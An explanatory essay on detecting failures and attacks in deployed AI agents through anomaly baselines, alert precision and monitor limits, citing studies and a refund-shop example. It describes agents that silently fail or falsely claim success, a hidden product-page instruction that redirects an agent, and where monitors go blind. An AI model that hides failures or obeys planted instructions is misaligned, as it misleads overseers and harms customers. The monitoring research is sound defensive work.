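| Learned from | Methods | Best AUROC | Range of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 7 | 0.596 (Gemma 4 E4B, a language model) | 0.378–0.594 |
| Correct actions only | 6 | 0.702 (DOMINANT) | 0.415–0.600 |
| A few labelled errors | 8 | 0.803 (DeepSAD) | 0.516–0.797 |
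| Full labels | 4 | 0.878 (XGBoost) | 0.796–0.863 |

Methods that learn a baseline from normal behaviour are in the second row, where the results are poor. A neural-network version of SVDD scored 0.592, although SVDD had come close to XGBoost in IBM's study. Many of the anomalies in that study were repeated steps, which a detector can find by counting, whereas a wrong sum may look like a right one. BlindGuard, designed for teams of agents, scored 0.415, which is worse than guessing.

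Even DOMINANT's 0.702 probably overstates how well it detects errors. DOMINANT learns to reconstruct the pattern of messages between agents and gives a high score to anything it reconstructs badly. When Ma and colleagues compared actions only with others of the same kind, its average AUROC over the seven kinds was 0.45. The overall score can be higher because some kinds of action fail much more often than others. On average, the agents got the final reading wrong 41% of the time, but got the closing check on whether the puzzle was solved wrong only 1.2% of the time. A detector can therefore raise its overall AUROC by scoring every final reading above every closing check, even if it can't tell a right reading from a wrong one.

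The published error rates allow a rough estimate of how well this trick could work. If the five kinds of action that every puzzle requires were equally common, a rule that scored each action only by how often its kind fails would have an AUROC of about 0.76, higher than any method that learned only from correct actions. XGBoost averaged 0.78 within the separate kinds, so it had learned to use more than the kind of action. The largest Gemma model, when shown three correct and three wrong examples, scored 0.628 overall but 0.71 within kinds, about the same as two of the fully supervised methods.

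Averaged over all the methods, errors in choosing the next puzzle were the hardest to detect, at 0.51, and errors in solving the clue were the easiest, at 0.64. Errors that made the agents fail a puzzle were not necessarily easier to detect. Detectors trained without labelled errors often did worse on them, because a wrong answer can look reasonable, while fully supervised methods reached 0.80 to 0.88.

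Results also varied with the model that produced the traces. Detection was generally easier on DeepSeek-R1 and harder on the two GPT models. For the largest Gemma model with examples, the gap between the easiest and hardest model approached 0.38. The supervised methods varied much less, but this doesn't show that they would work on a new model. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the actions to training and 20% to testing, so all five models could appear in both sets. Actions from the same run could also appear in both sets, which may have made the test easier. To simulate an upgrade, they would have had to train on four models and test on the fifth.

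### Comparing a baseline with simple rules

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked how closely a much simpler rule could match a detector's score. They studied silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task undone but reports no error and answers politely. Their agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B, served simulated airline and retail customers. A run counted as a success if the database ended up in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer.

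Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. The researchers treated these as trusted and learned the baseline from them. The agent failed far more often than one a company would deploy, so it is a poor substitute for such an agent, but it provided plenty of failures to detect.

The baseline uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Just before each action, the monitor reads a list of d activations, here 4,096 of them. It compares each with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the steps of the trusted runs. The score of step t is

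zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) ÷ σ‖ ÷ √d

where hₜ is the list of activations at that step and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. If every activation lies exactly one standard deviation from its mean, the score is 1. With only two activations, one and three standard deviations away, it would be √(1 + 9) ÷ √2 = 2.24. A run's score is the highest score among its steps, so one very odd step is enough to make the whole run look odd.

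The alarm threshold also comes only from trusted runs. The company chooses α, the share of good runs it is willing to flag, and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the trusted scores. With α = 10% and 64 trusted runs, about six score above the threshold. The monitor may have other signals, such as tool errors or the wording of the run. If so, it standardises each one on the trusted runs, adds them with equal weight and applies the same threshold rule to the total.

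The researchers never scored a trusted run against a baseline that included that run. On an earlier set of 165 runs, skipping this precaution raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.842 even though the detector had not improved.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
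| Similarity of the text to trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Verdict of another language model | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

On the airline tasks, counting steps did almost as well as reading 4,096 activations, so comparing 0.787 only with guessing, without the second and third rows, would overstate what the activations add. The activations are clearly better on the retail tasks, so they do contain information that a step count misses. Naagarajan and Streif emphasise the gain of 0.147 over transcript length, but step count was the stronger simple rule, and the gain over that is only 0.071.

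Removing the part of each score that transcript length could predict lowered the activations' AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679. The AUROC was 0.624 on failures without any tool error in a combined set of runs. This is probably the fairest figure for failures that leave no visible sign, and it is only modestly better than chance.

Simple rules can also show when a pattern holds for only one kind of task. Failed airline runs tended to be long because the agent kept trying before it gave up, whereas failed retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. A detector that learned to flag long runs from airline data would do slightly worse than chance on retail data, but an evaluation that reported only its airline score would not show this.

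Length and step count are easy to calculate, so there is little reason to leave them out of an evaluation. Other controls depend on the data. For Sanna's traces, one could train a detector on the timing features alone, and for the puzzle rooms, score actions by type. If a simple rule does as well as the complicated detector, a company can use the rule instead because it is cheaper and easier to understand.

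A control can also reveal a problem with the labels. Naagarajan and Streif tested methods for naming the step at which a run went wrong. On one set of failed retail runs, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, while the method based on activations was right 12%. Most of these agents had given up, and the researchers' convention was to label that point, usually the last step, as the decisive one. By replaying runs, they could confirm that a particular action had made success impossible in only 66 of the 596 failures in the larger set. For confirmed cases like these, simple rules based on a step's position did about as well as guessing.

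The language model that judged the runs labelled 99% of them failures, so the researchers ranked the runs by the probability it gave to that label. The ranking separated successes from failures no better than chance. The judge read the conversation but couldn't inspect the database, and a successful run may end with the same polite message as a failed one. The test covered only one model with one set of instructions, and a judge with access to the database might do much better.

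### Changes outside the agent

Text similarity had done much better in an earlier test in which GPT-4o played the customer, with an AUROC of 0.805. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, and kept the agent and its settings the same, the AUROC for text similarity fell to 0.547. The AUROC for the activations went from 0.781 to 0.810. The two tests contained only 21 and 13 successful runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop for text similarity is large.

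The same thing could happen to the shop even if it didn't change its agent. If many customers started using AI assistants to write their complaints, the conversations would read differently, and a baseline built on the earlier wording might stop working.

### When to relearn the baseline

A new model is the clearest reason to relearn the baseline. A baseline made of activations may not fit the new model, since activation vectors have 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in the 70B version. Baselines built on timing or wording will still produce scores, which is more dangerous because the scores may look valid. Sanna recommends retraining every quarter and immediately after a major model update, and collecting at least 100 traces from a new model before using it.

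Sanna also suggests keeping the old traces and adding the new ones. This suits a detector that takes the model version as an input, but it can make a simple baseline misleading. Suppose the old model takes two seconds per step and the new one takes eight. If the shop pools equal numbers of runs from both, the average is five seconds, so a run at that speed looks normal although neither model works at that speed. The shop should record the model version with every run and keep a separate baseline for each version. It can't do this reliably if a provider switches models without telling its customers.

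None of the three studies tested a new tool or a rewritten prompt, but we can predict some of the effects from how baselines work. If the refund agent gets a fifth tool, for checking stock, the number of possible transitions rises from 16 to 25. The nine new transitions have never occurred, so the first legitimate stock checks will score as highly unusual. The shop might be able to keep its figures for refund amounts and relearn only the transitions.

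A changed prompt can affect any feature, and the size of the edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Telling the agent to "be brief" might shorten every email without changing the tool calls. Telling it to get a person's approval before each refund changes the order of the calls, so runs from before the change no longer belong in the baseline.

Some changes matter much less. Naagarajan and Streif raised their airline agent's temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. The old baseline's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and relearning the baseline brought it back to 0.814. With so few successful runs, these differences could be due to chance.

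But the old threshold can stop working even if AUROC holds steady, because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks runs. If an update doubles every run's score, the ranking stays the same, but nearly every good run may now exceed the threshold. So the shop also needs to check how many good runs the detector flags. If it set the threshold to flag 10% of good runs, it should expect about 10 flags, give or take three, among 100 runs that a person has checked and found good. If it gets 25, the baseline no longer fits.

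The shop should test for missed failures too, since a baseline can start to raise too few alerts as well as too many. Following the example of the puzzle rooms, it could keep a fixed set of made-up refund requests with known correct outcomes, including some the agent should refuse, and run them through each new version with payments and emails switched off. Ma and colleagues designed their benchmark to be rerun in this way because they expect new models, settings or components to make detectors trained on earlier traces less accurate.

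Relearning may not take many runs. In a test on the earlier set, Naagarajan and Streif's activation baseline lost little accuracy when they cut the trusted runs from 21 to five. But they advise a separate baseline for each deployment, and a few runs will miss rare jobs.

As with the first baseline, someone has to check the new runs before the detector learns from them, because they may contain mistakes. GPT-5.4, for example, chose the wrong puzzle about a third of the time. Meanwhile, the shop can rely on the manager's written rules, because a $500 limit on refunds applies regardless of which model issues them.

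## What past behaviour cannot show about what is allowed

The shop couldn't recover the manager's $500 limit from its log, but it can learn many other things. It can count how often something happened, such as the 800 late refunds in 10,000 runs. If it also has a list of the agent's permissions, it can find those the agent never used and perhaps withdraw them. It can notice when a run contains something new, such as the first refund to a customer in Norway. It can also detect when a rate changes. If 300 of the late refunds fell in the first 5,000 runs and 500 in the second 5,000, the rate rose from 6% to 10%, a far larger increase than chance would normally produce.

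An audit log can show how often an agent issued late refunds, but a manager still has to decide whether late refunds are acceptable. If 8% of refunds are late, the agent may often be breaking the rule on refund deadlines, or the staff may have stopped caring about that rule a year ago.

### A $480 refund fits many limits

The largest refund in the log is $480, which is consistent with a limit of $500, a limit of $1,000 or no limit at all. Ten thousand runs without a larger refund would be evidence for a low limit if customers had often asked for more. But if the shop sells very few items above $480, the log would look much the same under all three policies.

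In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a general result about problems of this kind. He studied how a learner could work out a language, treated simply as a set of sentences, from examples. The learner receives sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right language. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* gives the standard names for two ways of presenting the examples. A "text" contains every sentence in the language and no others. An "informant" contains every possible sentence, each labelled as belonging to the language or not. Gold showed that no method using texts can learn every language in a collection that includes all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

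The same reasoning works for refunds. Suppose the policy allows either every whole-dollar amount up to some limit or every whole-dollar amount without limit, and a program has to work out the rule from allowed refunds alone. If it sees only $1 refunds, it must eventually guess a limit of $1, or it would fail when the limit really is $1. Once it does, $2 refunds are mixed in until it guesses $2, then $3 refunds, and so on. If there is no limit, all these refunds are valid, yet the program keeps changing its guess forever. If it instead settled on "no limit" at some point, it would stay wrong if the true limit was the largest refund so far.

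Gold's result concerns exact learning from examples in the worst possible order, and a shop can often manage with an approximate answer. If the program is told that a limit exists, it can guess the largest refund so far, which will be right once a refund at the limit has occurred. It could also be designed on the assumption that managers like round numbers, and guess $500. Both guesses are reasonable, but they depend on prior assumptions about the policy. The shop's log is worse than one of Gold's texts in one respect, because it includes 800 refunds that the policy forbids.

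Labelled examples remove the difficulty. A program can set no limit until it receives an amount labelled too large, and then estimate the limit as the largest allowed amount it has received so far. In the shop, the labels could come from refused requests. If the payment system refused a request for $520 because of the amount, and the $480 refund was allowed, the limit is at least $480 and below $520. The labels must include the reason for each refusal, because the system may also refuse a payment when a card has expired.

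A written specification could supply the limit directly. Otherwise, the program can ask the manager whether specific refunds are allowed. If the limit is a multiple of $10 between $480 and $1,000, there are 53 possibilities, and six yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, starting with whether a $740 refund is allowed. She could simply name the figure, but questions like these also work for rules she has never put into words. ActGov's safety assertions and VEPA's labels likewise add information about what is allowed that the traces lack.

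### What 3,000 clean runs rule out

An event may be missing from a log simply because it is rare. Suppose that in each run the agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

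After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.1%. The refund agent handles about 100 requests a day, so a month without an incident is compatible with an average of one incident every ten days. To lower the bound to one in a million, the shop would need three million clean runs, or about 82 years at the same volume.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. If the shop's checks catch only half of the misdirected emails, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

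An agent's runs are often not independent, because they share the same model, instructions and tools. Suppose the agent misdirects emails only on days when the address service is faulty, and then does so all day. Then 3,000 runs over 30 days are closer to 30 observations than to 3,000, and the shop can rule out only faults that affect more than about 10% of days. Attackers choose when to act, so a clean month is poor evidence that the next will be clean. A new model may also have a different error rate, in which case the count should start again from zero.

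The shop can do much better by creating the rare situation itself. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, and ordinary use produces only about three a month. The shop could write 300 such requests and give them to the agent with payments and emails switched off. If the agent handles them all correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is 1%. Since these are a thousandth of all requests, such failures should affect at most 0.001% of runs. The shop would need 300,000 clean ordinary runs to reach the same figure.

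This works only if the invented requests resemble the real ones, which is hard to guarantee when an attacker writes the real ones. Attackers may also send many more than one in 1,000 requests once they have found the shop.

### Low density depends on the scale

Many detectors estimate the probability density of normal data and flag whatever falls where the density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this can fail even if the detector has the exact distribution. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector should reach the same verdict on an event however somebody encodes it, provided that the encoding is continuous and reversible and so loses no information. Density breaks this principle. For a single feature x and a new encoding f(x),

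density of f(x) = density of x ÷ |slope of f at x|

An encoding that spreads values apart lowers their density, and one that pushes them together raises it.

Suppose refunds follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $50. The density at x dollars is e^(−x/50) ÷ 50, which peaks at $0 and falls steadily from there. A programmer might well store the natural logarithm of each amount instead, because refunds vary so much in size. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so the density on the log scale is x times the original density and peaks at $50.

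| Refund | Density on the dollar scale | Density on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.0181 | 0.090 |
| $50 | 0.0074 | 0.368 |
| $150 | 0.0010 | 0.149 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.005 on the dollar scale would pass the $5 refund and flag the $150 one, while a detector with a threshold of 0.1 on the log scale would do the opposite for the same two refunds.

Le Lan and Dinh show that how data is encoded can change which points look anomalous by density. If a shop replaces each refund amount with its percentile, every refund has the same density and none stands out. Under mild conditions, some encoding can produce almost any chosen ranking of the data. With two or more features, an encoding can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

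These are worst cases, and the paper acknowledges that people rarely choose features to mislead a detector. But an ordinary choice between measuring refunds in dollars and using the logarithm of dollars was enough to reverse the results above, and we can't tell from the refund records which scale is right.

One remedy is to use the probability of a range. The share of refunds between $100 and $200 is 11.7% on both the dollar and log scales, although someone has to choose the ranges. Another remedy is to divide the density of normal data by the density expected of bad data. If the shop thinks fraudulent refunds would be spread evenly between $0 and $500, their density is 0.002 per dollar, and the ratio is about 9 for a $5 refund and 0.5 for a $150 one. Switching to logs multiplies both densities by the refund amount, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio is only as reliable as the shop's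 guess about fraud, but the manager can see and question that guess.

Tool names have no density in this sense, so the formula doesn't apply to them. The shop still has to choose categories. A message to a courier counts as a common event if the log puts all emails in one category, but it may be the first of its kind if the log separates emails by type of recipient.

### When a detector can learn from normal data alone

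*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem more generally. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising data from a different source than the training examples. In the paper, detection is learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest achievable as the number of normal examples grows. The method must do this at a guaranteed rate for every pairing of normal and abnormal data under consideration.

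The first obstacle is that normal and abnormal data can overlap. Suppose 2% of good runs and 50% of bad runs read more than 20 customer records, and nothing else in the log separates them. If 1% of all runs are bad, flagging these runs would wrongly stop 1.98% of all runs, while allowing them would miss bad runs making up 0.5%, so allowing them causes fewer errors. If 10% are bad, flagging would wrongly stop 1.8% and allowing would miss 5%, so flagging causes fewer errors. A log of good runs doesn't show what share of all runs are bad or how many bad runs read more than 20 records, so a detector trained only on that log can't learn which choice causes fewer errors.

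Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that must hold if detection is to be learnable. If a share α of the data is abnormal, then

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal data + α × lowest error on abnormal data

Each term on the right-hand side can use a different detector. Both terms can be zero, because a detector that passes everything makes no errors on normal data and one that flags everything makes none on abnormal data. The left-hand side uses a single detector for both kinds of data, and that detector must make some errors wherever they overlap, so the condition fails and learning fails too.

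Removing the overlap isn't always enough. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a standard design, the researchers found that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The office assistant, for example, has only 20 combinations of tool and data. With enough good runs, the log will include every combination that good runs use regularly, and a detector can flag all the others. No log could cover every possible email in this way.

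Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for the ranking metric AUROC, so ranking runs instead of setting a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful, although their negative result is stronger. A lack of overlap between normal and abnormal data is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the detector can draw any boundary and take as many examples as it needs. But detection becomes learnable if all abnormal data lie more than a known distance from all normal data. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a normal example and flag the rest. Without overlap, detection is also learnable if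 the density of either the normal or the abnormal data is smooth enough. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like these.

Some of the shop's worries have such a gap. For example, a run that reads 4,000 customer records is far from runs that read one to three. The manager's written rules have no gap, since a $500 refund is permitted without approval and a $501 refund is not, and the deadline separates day 30 from day 31. The largest logged refund is $480, so a detector that allowed a margin of $40 around each logged refund would pass both the $500 refund and the $501 refund. The size of any gap, like density, also depends on how the shop encodes its data.

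### The same calls for different purposes

Two runs can produce identical logs even when only one of them should have happened. Suppose the office assistant searches the delivery records, summarises the late deliveries and emails the summary to a courier. In one run, the manager asked for this. In another, she asked only for a summary of a supplier's product page, and the page contained a hidden instruction to send the email.

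If the log keeps only the search, the summary and the email, any detector that uses the log has to give both runs the same score. Collecting more runs with the same fields wouldn't help, because these two would still be identical in the log.

If the log also recorded the manager's request and where the assistant found the courier's address, a reviewer could see that she never asked for the email in the second run. These fields would expose the planted instruction, but they might not reveal a person's own purpose. An employee who asks for a list of customers may want to answer their complaints or take the list to a competitor, and could word the request the same way in either case.

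### Missing actions

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule by failing to do something. Suppose the shop requires the refund agent to report every injury to a safety officer. A customer writes that her cracked kettle scalded her. The agent looks up the order, reads the rules, refunds $38 and emails a confirmation, as it did for the customer whose kettle merely arrived cracked.

A baseline could catch a missing injury report if the agent normally reports injuries and the features include what the customer wrote. If the agent has never reported an injury, the omission is part of its usual behaviour, and software can look for it only after somebody writes down the requirement to report.

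Even when a requirement is written down, a monitor may be unable to enforce it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and can't be undone by later ones.

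His example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs just two states, one before the program has read a file and one after. If the program tries to send a message in the second state, the monitor stops it. Limits on who may open which file also qualify, because the violation is complete when somebody attempts the forbidden operation.

"Report every injury eventually" is not a safety property, because however long the safety officer has waited, the agent might still send the report. Adding a deadline, as in "Report every injury within 24 hours", makes it one, because nothing the agent does after the deadline can repair the violation. Schneider makes the same point about access to a shared resource. A policy that nobody may be locked out forever becomes a safety property only if it sets a maximum waiting time.

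The deadline makes the omission detectable, but stopping the agent at hour 24 won't inform the safety officer. The shop would do better to alert a person after a few hours, or to let the monitor send the report itself.

### Policies that no single run can break

Schneider also points out that some policies depend on more than one possible run. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory of such policies in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property classifies each trace as acceptable or unacceptable, while a hyperproperty applies to the whole set of traces a system can produce, so a trace may be acceptable in one system and not in another.

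Their main example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users can observe. A similar policy for the shop might be that a private note in a customer's record must not affect her refund. Suppose the note mentions that she once complained to a newspaper, and the agent refuses her request. The manager can't tell from the trace whether the note made a difference. He would need to know what the agent would have done with the same request and no note, and the log may contain no such run.

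Information can also leak in pieces. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. Releasing one share in a run may be harmless, but the system must not release all k across its runs. An agent that emailed a tenth of the customer list to the same address in each of ten runs would cause a similar problem. A limit on the size of each email might miss this, but a check on the total sent to each address would catch it.

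This suggests checking many hyperproperties by examining several runs together. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy k-safety if every violation shows up in some group of at most k runs. They prove that one can check such a policy by treating k copies of the system as a single larger system and checking an ordinary safety property of it. For example, a rule that identical requests must get identical answers, whatever the private note contains, needs two copies.

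The shop's 10,000 runs form about 50 million pairs, but probably very few of those pairs differ only in the note. It would be easier to create such pairs by copying a request that contains the note, deleting the note from the copy and running both versions with payments switched off. Because agents choose their actions partly at random, different outcomes in one pair are only weak evidence that the note made a difference. If the agent granted refunds in 90 of 100 runs without the note and 70 of 100 runs with it, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

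For some policies, no finite group of runs is enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a policy that the mean response time over all runs must be at most one second. However slow the runs so far, enough fast ones could still bring the mean down to the limit. A company can instead require every response to arrive within a second. This stricter policy guarantees the mean, and a monitor can check it one run at a time, but it forbids occasional slow responses that the original policy allows.

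## From anomaly scores to alerts and action

After a detector scores the refund agent's runs, the shop has to decide which runs a person should review and what to do about them. Both decisions depend on precision, the share of flagged runs that are actually bad. A detector with excellent precision in a research paper can have very poor precision in a shop, where bad runs are probably much rarer.

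### Why most alerts can be false

Precision depends on recall (r), the false-positive rate (f, the share of good runs that the detector flags) and the base rate (π, the share of all runs that are bad). Out of N runs, πN are bad and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are good, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Therefore

precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. Axelsson (1999) used it to argue that false alarms are the limiting factor in intrusion detection. People tend to overlook the base rate when judging such figures, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

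*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considers a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Recall has much less effect on precision, the share of alerts that are real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, cutting recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%.

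TraceAegis, which checks the order and meaning of tool calls, looks less impressive under the same formula. On the clinic agent with GPT-OSS-120B, Liu and colleagues report a precision of 92.7%, a recall of 97.0%, and an accuracy that implies equal numbers of good and bad runs. The 23 false alarms among 300 good runs give a false-positive rate of about 7.7%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 runs.

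| Share of runs that are bad | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,500 | 3,833 | 92.7% |
| 10% | 9,700 | 6,900 | 58.4% |
| 1% | 970 | 7,590 | 11.3% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 7,659 | 1.3% |

Only the first row's precision comes from the paper. The other rows are calculations that assume recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same in real use. If one run in 1,000 is bad, there are about 79 false alerts for each real one. In that case, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 7.7% to about 0.1% for half the alerts to be real.

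Other detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tested one with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the good runs were hard to tell from attacks.

Naagarajan and Streif found precision of 97% to 99% on a set of runs of which 87% had failed. They calculate that the precision of their combined detector would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

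*StepShield* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a language model that judges agents' runs. The model caught 95.4% of bad runs and flagged 5.6% of good ones. Its precision was about 60% on a test set where 8.1% of runs were bad, which the paper calls a realistic base rate. That rate seems high for routine work, and if one run in 1,000 were bad, the model's precision would be 1.7%. A rule-based detector in the same test flagged 86% of bad runs but also 78% of good ones. Its precision was 8.9%, hardly better than the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random.

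*PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at a stated base rate and the share of bad runs the detector misses. This is good practice because a company can replace the stated rate with its own estimate.

False alarms also change how people treat real ones. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He also mentions old advice to burglars to set off the alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

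### Thirty alerts from 1.8 million prompts

Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described a detector that Salesforce runs on Agentforce, its platform where customers build their own agents, in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at a security conference in March. Most of the details here are second-hand, from a website's summary of the transcript, also called *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026). According to the summary, the platform handles about 1.8 million prompts a day for 55,000 organisations, and more than 12,000 different agents are active daily. The detector produces fewer than 30 alerts a day that need investigation.

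The prompts are customers' data, so Salesforce doesn't read them. The detector instead uses what the agents do, such as how often they query a database, how much of the data they read, and whether they open fields that are sensitive or that agents rarely touch. It measures how many standard deviations each session is from the baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation, and combines the results.

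Two ideas for features failed. The first, a score for query complexity, mostly reflected the agent's design, because the agents write the queries themselves. The team had built it expecting attackers to write complicated queries. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better. The second idea was to combine information from several tables to give each query more context. This took too much computing, and switching to a single table cut retraining time to a third.

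At the time of the talk, the system was a pilot that ran in batches, so an alert arrived 12 to 24 hours after the behaviour it flagged. Salesforce also expects many false alarms during roughly the first 14 days of a new agent's operation, while the baseline has little data.

Fewer than 30 alerts is manageable. Levi writes in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* that Salesforce's security staff already deal with several hundred alerts a day from other sources, and that a triage agent now looks at those first. By comparison, a detector with TraceAegis's false-positive rate would raise about 138,000 alerts on 1.8 million good runs.

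The website calls the result a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 60,000 to 1, but that figure is the number of prompts divided by the number of alerts, so it doesn't measure how many alerts were real. Salesforce was still building a process to record whether each alert had been correct.

The number of alerts is an even worse guide to what the detector missed. Suppose all 30 alerts on one day are real. The detector caught every bad session if there were 30 that day, but only 1% of them if there were 3,000. Salesforce would receive the same 30 alerts in both cases. Even a detector that scores sessions at random would produce 30 alerts a day if the threshold were set so that only 30 sessions exceeded it.

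To estimate the misses, somebody has to examine unflagged sessions. A random sample is the fairest method, but it has to be large. As with the refund agent's 3,000 clean runs, finding no problems in 3,000 unflagged sessions can't rule out that 0.1% of all unflagged sessions are missed cases. On a platform with a million sessions a day, that could mean up to 1,000 missed cases daily.

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by also sampling sessions just below the threshold, where bad ones should be more common than at lower scores. Databricks, a data company, says that automatic triage of its low-severity security alerts had a true-positive rate ten times that of its high- and medium-severity escalations. Databricks is describing its own product, but the result suggests that cases below a cut-off may not be harmless.

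A company can also plant attacks and count how many the detector finds. Salesforce plans such an exercise, in which one team attacks agents in a controlled environment and another adjusts the detector. This would measure recall only on the attacks that the first team thought of.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose each alert takes $5 worth of an employee's time to review, and delaying a good refund costs the shop another $3 by annoying customers. If the shop misses a bad run, it loses M dollars. The next table compares three thresholds over 10,000 runs, ten of them bad. It assumes that a review always identifies a bad run and prevents the whole loss.

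| Threshold | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Precision | Total cost if M = $100 | If M = $1,000 | If M = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 799 | 1.1% | $6,537 | $7,437 | $16,437 |
| Medium | 7 | 100 | 6.5% | $1,135 | $3,835 | $30,835 |
| High | 3 | 10 | 23.1% | $795 | $7,095 | $70,095 |
| No detector | 0 | 0 | – | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Each threshold is the cheapest for one value of M. The low threshold has very low precision, but it is worth having if a miss costs $10,000. If a miss costs $100, both the low and the medium threshold cost more than having no detector. *An Evaluation of the Minimum Expected Cost Metric for Intrusion Detection Systems* examines a formal version of this comparison, which uses Bayes' rule to find the point with the lowest expected cost on a detector's curve of recall against false alarms.

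The shop can make the same comparison for a single run. If the run is bad with probability p, a review costs R and an unnecessary delay costs F, then a review is worthwhile when

pM > R + (1 − p)F, which means p > (R + F) ÷ (M + F)

For a $38 refund, this gives 8 ÷ 41, so the shop should review the run only if the chance of a problem is above 19.5%. For a $480 refund, the threshold is 1.7%. If the shop used one threshold for all refunds, it would therefore waste time on small ones or let too many large ones through.

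Here M is the loss that the review can still prevent. If the $480 has already been paid out and the shop usually recovers a quarter of such payments, M falls to $120 and the figure rises to 6.5%. An alert that arrives a day late therefore needs stronger evidence to justify a review than one that arrives before the payment.

An anomaly score isn't a probability, so the shop has to estimate p from runs that people have reviewed. If four of 200 reviewed runs with similar scores turned out to be bad, p is about 2% for that range. These estimates will be rough at first, and the shop needs new ones when it replaces the agent's model.

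Staff time may be a tighter limit than money. Naagarajan and Streif recommend choosing the threshold based on how many alerts a team can handle. Help Net Security reports that just over half of respondents to the Abnormal AI survey typically need at least four hours after detecting a behavioural anomaly to finish the investigation and repairs. That figure is elapsed time and includes anomalies in the behaviour of people as well as agents, but a team working at this pace would struggle with a hundred alerts a day.

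*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent claimed success without completing its task. When limited to flagging 10% of runs, a small conventional detector found 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best language-model judge found 13% under the same limit. The study recommends using the detector to sort runs for human review, but not to act on its own.

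Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes. If only 0.1% of runs are bad and the shop flags 10% of all runs, no detector can exceed 1% precision, because there are a hundred flags for each bad run.

Waiting for more evidence is another option. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Suppose one customer account in 1,000 is fraudulent, and TraceAegis's rates apply to each of the account's runs. The chance that an account is fraudulent is then 1.3% after one alert, 14% after two in a row and 67% after three.

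This calculation overstates the benefit of waiting because it treats the alerts as independent. An honest customer who buys lamps in bulk may trigger the same false alarm on every return. Waiting also gives a thief time for two more refunds, so it suits small losses much better than a leak of customer records.

### Matching the response to the harm

After an alert, the shop could log the run for a later check, ask a person before the action goes ahead, delay the action, block it, or suspend the agent. The choice should depend on both how unusual the action is and whether the shop can undo it.

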